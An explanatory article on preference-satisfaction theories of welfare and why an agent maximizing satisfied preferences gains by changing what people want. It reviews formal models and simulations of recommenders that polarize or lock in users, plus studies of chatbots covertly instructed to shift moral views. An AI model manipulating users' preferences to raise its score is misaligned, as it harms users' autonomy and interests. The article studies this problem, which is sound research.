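# Maximizing satisfied preferences and the incentive to change what people want

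## What it means to satisfy a preference, and why anyone would maximize it

Preference satisfaction is a standard for judging how well things go for people by whether they get what they want. Economists use it to compare policies, some moral philosophers use it to define right action, and AI researchers have adopted it as a goal for machines. One difficulty is that preferences change, and other people, institutions and machines can change them. An agent whose only task is to satisfy preferences may therefore succeed by changing what people want.

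A preference is an attitude that favours some state of affairs, such as one's daughter passing an exam. Strictly, a preference ranks one option above another, while a desire can have a single object, but the words are interchangeable when no options are being compared. A preference is satisfied when the state of affairs it favours is the case and frustrated when it is not, whether or not the person knows. If the daughter has passed, her mother's preference is satisfied days before the results arrive. If she failed but a clerical error shows a pass, the preference is frustrated, however happy the results make her mother. That happiness is felt satisfaction, the experience or belief of having got what one wanted, which can occur whether or not the preference is satisfied.

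### The desire-satisfaction theory

According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied and badly to the extent that their desires are frustrated. Most adherents give stronger desires more weight. Heathwood (2014) reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that they agree less on whether it also matters how long someone has held a desire. In the theory's simplest form, a person's well-being is the sum of s × x over all their desires, where s is the strength of a desire and x is +1 if it is satisfied and −1 if it is frustrated. The main rivals are hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for people and only pain is bad for them, and objective-list theories, which hold that things like knowledge or friendship benefit people whether or not they want them.

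Ancient and medieval philosophers mostly raised the view in order to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles defends it, arguing that people should let their desires grow as large as possible and then satisfy them all. The idea of cultivating desires in order to satisfy them is therefore about as old as the theory. Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* may contain the first in-depth discussion of the view, though Sidgwick didn't endorse it. The view took hold in the twentieth century, most deeply among economists.

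Under preference utilitarianism, the right act is the one that maximizes overall preference satisfaction, counting everyone the act affects. R. M. Hare defended this view, as did Peter Singer for much of his career. A person can accept the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being and still reject preference utilitarianism. For example, a doctor might think that patients' lives go well when they get what they want, yet refuse to sacrifice one patient to satisfy five others. Accepting a theory of well-being doesn't by itself commit anyone to maximizing well-being. The incentive to tamper with desires appears once someone or something tries to maximize total preference satisfaction.

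### Which desires count

Anyone who wants to compute that total has to decide whether to count the desires people actually have or the desires they would have if they knew more. Heathwood imagines someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response, which goes back to Sidgwick, is to count idealized preferences, roughly what the person would want if fully informed. Heathwood thinks the example does not require this. Eating the pie satisfies one desire and then frustrates many others, including the desire not to feel sick, so a theory that counts only actual desires can also conclude that the pie is bad for the person on balance. The reply seems right, though it does not help with a person whose ignorance never frustrates any of their actual desires.

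A theorist must also decide how to count desires over a lifetime. One method adds up every satisfied and frustrated desire, and another ranks whole lives by how much the person wants to lead them. These methods can disagree, since a person may prefer a life with less satisfaction, for instance by choosing a hard career full of failed attempts over an easy one full of modest successes. But the second method works only for those who have desires about their lives as a whole, and animals and some people have none. Hare instead counted only desires about what happens at the time of the desire, so a wish formed at twenty about life at sixty doesn't count unless the person still has it at sixty.

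The hardest decision is whether all of a person's desires bear on that person's own good. Suppose someone wants snow in the mountains only for a ski trip, then cancels the trip, and it snows anyway. The snow does them no good, so most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. In a harder example from Derek Parfit, he meets a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees the stranger again. The stranger's recovery satisfies Parfit's desire, but it is difficult to believe that it makes Parfit's life better.

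Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for states of affairs that require the person's own existence at the time. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but it also excludes a supporter's desire for their team to win, which can be as intense as any desire they have for themselves. Another restriction counts a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. This includes the supporter's desire and excludes the one about the stranger, but it implies that a spouse's secret affair does not harm someone who never finds out and whose life it does not otherwise affect. Heathwood notes that some philosophers prefer to accept that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit.

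A theorist who excludes desires simply because their objects are worthless has, to that extent, given up the theory. John Rawls imagined a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass on well-trimmed lawns. Excluding this desire because counting grass is a poor way to live relies on a standard of the good that does not come from desire.

### Reasons for a preference standard

Despite the trouble over which desires to count, the theory is popular, partly because it respects people's own view of their lives. Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. It is hard to see how we benefit a woman by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. The economist John Harsanyi stated the idea as a principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that the final criterion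 of what is good for an individual is that individual's own informed wants and preferences.

There is also a political argument for judging welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asks what public standard a society of people with conflicting ideals could use to judge how well each person's life is going. The standard should give each person's aims roughly the importance that the person gives them, and it should avoid ranking one reasonable conception of the good life above another. Richard Arneson argued that a preference standard does both as well as anything can. Arneson describes the good as "an empty basket" that each individual's considered evaluations fill. A state that adopts this standard can help a monk and a racing driver equally without judging the value of prayer or speed. Voorhoeve objects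 that people also care about which preferences they have, and can change their minds about which ones they want to have.

Economists had a more practical reason, which was measurement. In 1920, A. C. Pigou still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he saw that a science had to be based on something measurable. He proposed to measure those states indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. They could then infer preferences from choices, an approach known as revealed preference.

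John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to attach numbers to preferences. The outcome a person likes best gets the value 1, and the one they like least gets 0. Any other outcome gets the value p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. One of Voorhoeve's characters, an artist called Paul, is indifferent between life as a struggling artist and a gamble with an 80% chance of artistic success and a 20% chance of being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, so the struggling life gets 0.8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, such a function represents them, and the person can be viewed as maximizing its expected value. Because the zero and the unit are a matter of choice, the numbers represent how Paul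 ranks his own options and by how much, but not whether his 0.8 is more or less than a banker's 0.8. A preference utilitarian who wants to add the two needs some further basis for comparing them.

Last, the standard looks simple, because nobody has to write down what is good. An objective-list theorist has to list the goods and defend each one. A desire theorist can argue that friendship and knowledge look like universal goods because nearly everyone wants them, and that they may do little for the rare person who has no interest in them. The standard may be less simple, though, once someone has to decide which desires count.

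### From welfare to machines

A machine that optimizes needs a quantity to increase, and a utility function inferred from choices supplies one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued most prominently for building AI on this basis. In what Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model of AI, designers specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell regards this as a mistake, since people can almost never state what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue a misstated objective just as effectively as a correct one. The alternative, from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, rests on three principles, which Russell restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

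- The machine has a single objective, to maximize the realization of human preferences.
- At the start it is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Researchers model this arrangement as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows the payoff function, but the robot starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it as it observes what the human does or says. Under the model's assumptions, a robot that is uncertain what the human wants has no incentive to stop the human from switching it off, because the attempt is evidence that the robot was doing something unwanted.

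Behaviour is imperfect evidence of preferences, though. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed a chess player was perfectly rational would infer from a blunder that the player wanted to lose. The most common correction in machine learning is to assume that people choose well only on average, with the probability of choice c proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of c). When β is zero, choices are random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably.

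The idea has spread well beyond Russell's own programme. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes at length a "preferentist" approach that it describes as dominant in both the theory and the practice of making AI systems act according to human values. As the paper describes it, the approach includes the claims that a system aligned with one person should maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should maximize their aggregate preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts from Russell's three principles and calls the outlook behind them utilitarian, but declines to endorse it.

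Benavoli and colleagues also describe how developers commonly use preferences to train chatbots. A language model produces two answers to the same request, a person picks one, and developers use many such picks to train a second model that predicts which answers people will favour. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. The person picking an answer expresses a preference about only a few paragraphs of text, whereas Russell means preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones.

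Russell saw early on that preference change is a problem for the first principle. *If We Succeed* lists the "plasticity" of human preferences among the open research problems. If a person wants something different in 2035 from what they wanted in 2022, it is unclear whether the machine should serve the earlier preferences, the later ones, or some average. The machine might also subtly influence a person's surroundings to gradually make their preferences easier to satisfy. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda bring people to comply with existing power structures. Banning preference change would hardly solve the problem, since newborns lack adult preferences and have to acquire them somehow. The other two principles don't appear to help much either, because they govern how the machine learns what people want and place no explicit limit on how it may change those wants.

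### Two ways to match a desire and the world

Ann wants an apple but has a banana, so her preference is frustrated. Someone can end the frustration by giving her an apple or by getting her to want the banana instead.

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call "direction of fit." If Ann believes she has an apple but has a banana, her belief is mistaken, and she ought to change it to fit the world. If she wants an apple but has a banana, she has made no mistake, and she wants the world to change to fit her desire. Giving her an apple does this, but getting her to want the banana changes her desire to fit the world, as though it were a mistaken belief.

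The definition of satisfaction does not record the direction. Score Ann's situation 1 if she has the fruit she wants and 0 if she does not:

| | Ann wants | Ann has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | banana | 0 |
| After someone changes the world | apple | apple | 1 |
| After someone changes the desire | banana | banana | 1 |

If someone asks Ann at the start whether she would rather get the apple or have her desire changed, she will presumably choose the apple. But once her desire has changed, she will correctly say that she has the fruit she wants.

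## Why a maximizer of satisfied preferences gains by changing them

In 1982 John Rawls argued that people who treat the satisfaction of desire as the only good must be ready to give up their commitments whenever different ones promise more satisfaction. He imagined a society whose members all compare lives with a single function, u(x, y), where x describes a person's circumstances, such as income and rights, and y describes the person, including their desires and abilities. Even when x is fixed, people can raise u by changing what they want, which is part of y. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* quotes Rawls's remark that such people must be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties". Rawls thought this left them with no way of life that was really theirs.

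Rawls was writing about people who revise their own aims. An agent that maximizes satisfaction for other people can vary their circumstances or their desires too, and the argument that it will change their desires has four premises:

1. Only the total amount of preference satisfaction counts.
2. Some preferences are cheaper to satisfy than others.
3. The agent can alter people's preferences.
4. The satisfaction gained by altering them exceeds the satisfaction lost in doing so.

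If all four are true, the agent's best plan is to change people's preferences. Suppose a hundred people each want a yacht, and the agent can afford either one yacht or a hundred kites. It can satisfy only one person if it leaves their desires alone, but it can satisfy all hundred if it persuades them to want kites instead. Persuading them is therefore the better plan unless it is very expensive.

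Zinke, who also gives the example of Ann and her apple, argues that even in ordinary morality, satisfying people's preferences can involve changing them as well as giving people what they already want. Suppose Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents can best spare her a frustrated desire by interesting her in painting or sports. Later Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains, while her fiancé Ben wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. A friend who wants both of them to be satisfied should try to change one of their minds. Cases like these make it hard to rule out all attempts to change preferences.

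### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke then imagines a machine that takes the same method to its limit. It deletes all of a person's frustrated desires and installs desires of maximal strength for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even and the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, the person comes to want both intensely. Once everyone is plugged in, they all want the world to be exactly as it is. A preference utilitarian who accepts both ways of satisfying a desire seems obliged to plug themselves and everyone else into the machine.

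Under the formula s × x, the machine can raise well-being by deleting frustrated desires or adding satisfied ones. Suppose Ann has three desires, with strengths 8, 5 and 3, and only the weakest is satisfied. Her well-being is 3 − 8 − 5 = −10. Deleting the two frustrated desires raises it to 3. If the machine then gives her n new desires of strength 10, each for something that is already true, her well-being rises to 3 + 10n. Deletion can add at most the combined strength of the frustrated desires, which is 13 here, but new desires can keep raising her well-being as long as there are facts left to want.

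Zinke finds the machine just as troubling if it cannot add desires and may only change the content of those people already have. Ann would then have three satisfied desires with a total of 16, but she would have lost the two ambitions she cared about most.

Zinke admits that the machine poses no problem for readers who are happy with it. For everyone else, she sketches a rule that fits both the machine and the pop star: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. But she doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The natural reasons for it are that people should shape their own desires or that their autonomy matters, and neither has an obvious place in a theory that values only satisfaction. A preference utilitarian could still adopt the rule as a precaution, on the grounds that tampering usually goes wrong. But they would have to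 drop it wherever tampering reliably works, including the case of the machine, which works perfectly.

### Preferences about preferences

Most people don't want anyone to tamper with their desires. Ann may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to change that ambition. The second desire is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. In Zinke's more forceful example, a person who prefers not to commit suicide today also strongly prefers that no neuroscientist remove that preference. If changing a desire frustrates preferences like these, it might lower total preference satisfaction.

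Zinke answers that the agent only has to work in the right order. Before it changes Ann's ambition, it removes her wish that nobody change the ambition. If Ann also has a third-order preference that protects this wish, the agent removes that preference first. If the hierarchy of preferences has no top, the agent changes every level at once. Each protective preference is gone by the time the agent changes what it protected, so the agent never acts against a preference that Ann still has.

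This works only if a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it. Suppose that on Monday Ann wants nobody ever to change her ambition. On Tuesday the agent removes this wish, and on Wednesday it removes the ambition. Ann didn't get what she wanted on Monday. Hare would ignore Monday's wish because Ann no longer has it, and Zinke's answer would succeed. A theorist who counts people's past wishes about the future has to count a loss, but it is finite, so the agent can outweigh it with a large enough gain.

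Some preferences don't fit into a hierarchy. Ann might want nobody to interfere with any of her preferences, including this one. The agent can't remove that preference first, because removing it would itself be interference. Zinke accepts that the agent must frustrate it, but points out that satisfying all Ann's other preferences may make up for this. If Ann's preference protects only itself, the agent can simply leave it satisfied and change all the others.

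So higher-order preferences reduce what a maximizer gains by tampering, but they don't rule tampering out. To rule it out, they would need a weight that no amount of other satisfaction could match, and no preference has such a weight in a sum of finite strengths.

### A decision process in which the reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, put the argument into mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the planning horizon of H steps.

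Their extension, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets the person who does the scoring change. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of cognitive states of the person, Θ
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ in Θ.

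A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. This makes the model broader than the informal argument, because a passing mood can count as a change of reward function. The model also uses people's ratings, whereas the desire theory uses facts about whether people got what they wanted, and the two can differ.

Under the objective that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, the person rates each step as they are at that step:

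U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

The person at the first step and the person at the third have no say over each other's steps. This is close to Hare's restriction to present desires about the present. It is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare for serving somebody whose preferences change, each giving different weight to past, present and future preferences.

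They assume that the agent has an inaction policy, under which it always does nothing, and define influence by comparison with it. The natural evolution of the person's reward function is the course it would take under inaction. A policy influences the person if it makes any other course more or less likely than inaction would. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the person, so there is no incentive in this sense if even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution unchanged.

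The definition requires no intention to influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that rewards only random behaviour. If random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the shift contributes nothing to the score.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such content. If the system shows it to him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if the system does nothing, he is his natural self at the next step. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

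| Bob's state | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

If the system always shows the content, natural Bob rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the second exposure at +100, which cancels the loss. From the third step on, the system is ahead:

| Steps | Total if it always does nothing | Total if it always shows the content |
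|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

For every horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. Once he is one, he wants the system always to show it, even if he reverts, so no policy is best by both sets of ratings.

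An incentive to influence people does not by itself make the influence wrong. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes while tired but welcomes once she has energy. Many people would approve of this nudge yet object to what happens to Bob. The mathematics can show that an objective rewards influence, but judging Bob's or Diana's case requires information that the model leaves out, just as justifying Zinke's rule required a reason from outside preference utilitarianism.

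A defender of real-time reward might object that the ratings are unrealistic. If natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first exposure far below −100, and lower still when many steps lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings until influencing Bob again yields more total reward, natural Bob could lower his in response, and the two could continue this way forever.

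A deeper difficulty is that the total adds ratings from two different versions of Bob. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so dividing all the conspiracy theorist's ratings by ten doesn't change his preferences. He now rates the content at +10 and inaction at −10. The system then never recovers the initial loss of 100, and the incentive disappears. The argument therefore depends on how the maximizer compares satisfaction across versions of a person. But it has to make some such comparison to compute a total, and it will gain from producing whichever version its scale makes easier to please, as long as the gain exceeds the satisfaction lost in making the change.

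In another example from Carroll and colleagues, both versions of a person prefer inaction to influence by a margin of 5. The original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The changed person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and reverts whenever the system does nothing. Over three steps, constant inaction scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system overrides a preference the person holds both before and after the change, only because the changed person rates both options higher.

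### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that patience makes tampering worthwhile, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect. It applies to processes with finitely many states and no chance, in which the person has two possible reward functions, old and new. The person acquires the new one only if the agent takes a particular influencing action in a state it can reach, and can never return to the old one. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he does return to his old reward function, but his case works in a similar way.

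The theorem concerns average reward in the long run. For a policy π that starts in world state s with a person in cognitive state θ, this is

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) × (total real-time reward over the first h steps).

Let s₀ be the starting state and s* the state the world is in just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s*, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε,

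where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the agent can keep the changed person more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the unchanged one, every optimal policy changes the person once the agent plans far enough ahead.

The proof compares a one-off loss with a lasting gain. The agent needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence, and it may lose a lot of reward on the way. After that it gains more than ε per step on average, so over h steps its lead grows roughly like εh. If the agent loses 1,000 points by changing someone and then gains one point per step, it makes up the loss after about 1,000 steps. The most worrying part of the result is that even a very small advantage is enough if it lasts.

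If the advantage fades, a longer horizon can remove the incentive again. In another of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone scores 1 per step. Influencing them scores −10 in each of the first two steps, 9 in the third, and one point less in each later step. Influence has the higher total score only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

Making the agent short-sighted, so that it never collects the later reward, doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues show why with the example of a recommender system that chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement immediately, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers their later engagement. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to any user who isn't yet disillusioned, because it doesn't count the later loss. A system with a long enough horizon shows news until the last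 step, when it switches to clickbait because it has no future engagement left to lose.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to find slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit of compulsive use. It is also not always clear how short-sighted a system is. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation with no explicit planning, but scored it by how long the user kept watching in that session, so the score still depended on what the user did after later recommendations. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence, so designers have to know which kinds are possible in a given setting before they can choose a horizon.

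### Where the argument fails

The argument fails if the agent can't affect what people want. In the model, this means every policy produces the natural evolution of the person's reward function. A thermostat that can only choose between 19 and 20 degrees probably comes close to meeting this condition, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day does not.

The system also has no incentive to change preferences if doing so loses more than it gains. Suppose that Bob, once he is a conspiracy theorist, rates everything at −100, including conspiracy content. The system can still convert him, but it never gains by doing so, however long its horizon. Even when a change would eventually produce a net gain, the system has no reason to make it if too few steps remain to recover the initial loss.

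Designers could try to impose such limits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how far a policy moves people's preferences from the course they would take under a baseline policy, and capping both the shift in any one step and the total over time. A cap of zero would prevent any shift from the baseline that the measure can detect. Any larger cap allows some influence, and because a maximizer would still gain by changing preferences, it would presumably make whichever permitted changes raise its score most.

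Finally, the argument fails if the score doesn't depend on the preferences that the agent changes. If the score at every step is based on natural Bob's ratings, the conspiracy theorist's +100 is never counted, and the best policy is to do nothing. The agent may still change someone as a side effect, if the actions that score best by the fixed ratings happen to alter the person, but it gains nothing from the new preferences themselves.

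### Cheaper, added and frozen desires

An agent that maximizes satisfied preferences may replace people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, give people more desires, or create more people. People often treat these three results as one. The four premises alone are enough for the agent to gain from the first, as when it persuades people who want yachts to want kites. It can do this without adding desires or people.

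An agent may also add desires, either by giving them to people who already exist or by creating new beings whose desires it can easily satisfy. The machine does the first when it makes Ann care about fish, as does Parfit's imagined addictive drug. Zinke notes that the machine would raise the total further by creating new beings, though her argument concerns only beings who already exist. Adding desires raises the total only if a new satisfied desire counts as a gain. If satisfied desires scored 0 and frustrated ones still scored minus their strength, the machine would have reason to delete Ann's frustrated ambitions, but it would gain nothing from making her care about fish. A theorist can therefore deny that adding satisfied desires is a gain and still face the problem of an agent making people's desires easier to satisfy.

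One attempt to solve that problem can freeze people's desires. If the score depends only on what people want at the start, the system gains nothing by making them easier to please. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he loses interest by chance, the system draws him back in, because his original ratings still decide the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They expect that a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may similarly encourage those patterns, even if the user was about to question them. Asking people again from time to time may not help, since people the system has kept from changing will probably give the same answers.

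Both dangers also appear in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which considers whole populations. One is the incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The other is that a system may follow people's past preferences too closely. Values drift from one generation to the next and can shift abruptly when conditions change, so a system tied to what people used to want serves them less and less well.

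## Evidence that recommender systems and chatbots shift what people want

The argument about maximizers concerns systems that are selected because changing what people want raises their score. For example, training might favour a recommender system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because converted users click more. The argument doesn't concern a system that converts Bob by accident and loses him as a user, or one that gains clicks by converting him but was chosen for an unrelated reason. Showing that a system fits the argument therefore takes evidence of three things: the system changes what people want, the change raises its score, and training or its designers selected it because of that gain. Experiments with people mostly test only the first. Simulations can test all three at once, but the researchers decide in advance how the simulated users respond.

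### Simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system starts to exploit its influence on its users. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning to predict better, but also by making its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones. It has an incentive to influence its users this way whenever doing so would improve its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it with enough training, and "hidden" if it would not. A system that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation may never learn that its recommendations can make users more predictable later, in which case the incentive stays hidden.

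They built a very small test to find out what reveals the incentive. A program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, did not exploit this. Adding population-based training could lead them to exploit it heavily. This method trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, so copies that have made their own later predictions easier tend to be kept.

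In a simulated news recommender, population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests than training without it, even though the system was scored the same way. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into their simulated users, so the experiment isn't evidence that real people's interests drift. It does show that selecting systems by their results can produce ones that exploit a previously unused opportunity to change users' interests. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the most successful one selects in a similar way.

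*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for this kind of selection. The test compares the actual recommender with one that goes through the same training in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would behave differently in at least one situation, the actual recommender "exploits" user tampering. The test excludes accidental influence. It is practical only in simulation, since nobody can switch off the effect of recommendations on real people.

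In their own simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scores a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. This rule is a crude version of a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can strengthen people's existing political views.

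The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half it gained clicks from the user, who had become more partisan. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because it could not polarize them. Surprisingly, the strategy brought little extra reward. A much simpler recommender, which guessed for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar amount. Yet when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the Q-learning system several times, it kept learning the polarizing strategy.

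*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extended the idea to deliberate manipulation by simulating recommenders with incentives to polarize or depolarize users. Sparr does not claim that any platform does this.

### Penalizing shifts in preference: the 2022 simulation

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should forecast how a recommender would change its users before they release it. The paper represents a user's preferences as a vector u, each item as a vector x, and the item's value to the user as the dot product u·x. At each step the recommender shows a list, and the user picks item x with a probability proportional to its share of the list times exp(β u·x), where β again measures how consistently the user chooses.

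The simulated users' preferences then change according to an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, but they give some weight to the preferences they already have. In the experiment, a preference was a direction on a circle, and users started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose more consistently when their preferences were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. They chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting users' preferences.

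Companies see users' clicks but not their preferences, so the predictor had to work from clicks too. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. A neural network took a user's history as input, estimated the user's next preferences, and used the choice rule to predict the next click from that estimate. They trained it to predict the recorded clicks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they used the network to simulate a click, added the click to the history, and repeated these steps. The network did almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change, though the method required knowing roughly how users choose.

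To decide which changes to penalize, Carroll and colleagues listed a few "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and penalized departures from them, rather than defining bad changes. Their two reference points were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random content. The random recommender stood in for having no recommender, though philosophers disagree about what the right baseline is. The penalized recommender maximized the sum of three scores, which value the same choices by the user's current preferences and by each reference point. If a recommender turns a news reader into a fan of celebrity gossip, the gossip scores well by the reader's current preferences but probably badly by the two reference points.

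| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short horizon, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalized long-horizon recommender scored best on the sum. The unpenalized short-horizon recommender scored 40% worse than it, and the unpenalized long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the short-horizon one. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender did best when judged only by users' current preferences, which are all that ordinary engagement measures. It had moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region.

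The 40% gap is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize the same sum used to compare the systems. The penalty also reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, a loss that would matter to a company. More usefully, the method still worked when the recommender trained only on users simulated by the network. When tested afterwards on the "true" users, the penalized version scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36.

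Later work has done more to develop the theory than to test it. The 2024 model of changing reward functions uses inaction rather than random recommendations as the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* turns the penalty into a cap. Neither includes a test on real users. Other researchers have begun running controlled experiments on people who talk to chatbots.

### Short conversations in the laboratory

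In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, among only 26 people. Ratings barely changed after neutral chats, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Effects on how severely people wanted to punish the acts were inconsistent.

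The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low first ratings also tend to move by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance as the explanation for the shift, but a larger study that randomly assigned the direction of the push would be more convincing.

Chatbots without persuasive instructions seem to have weaker or shorter effects. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults write advice about other people's dilemmas. Before writing, some talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. Straight afterwards, the chatbot users gave personal interests, such as their own success, more weight relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51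 standard deviations. This difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

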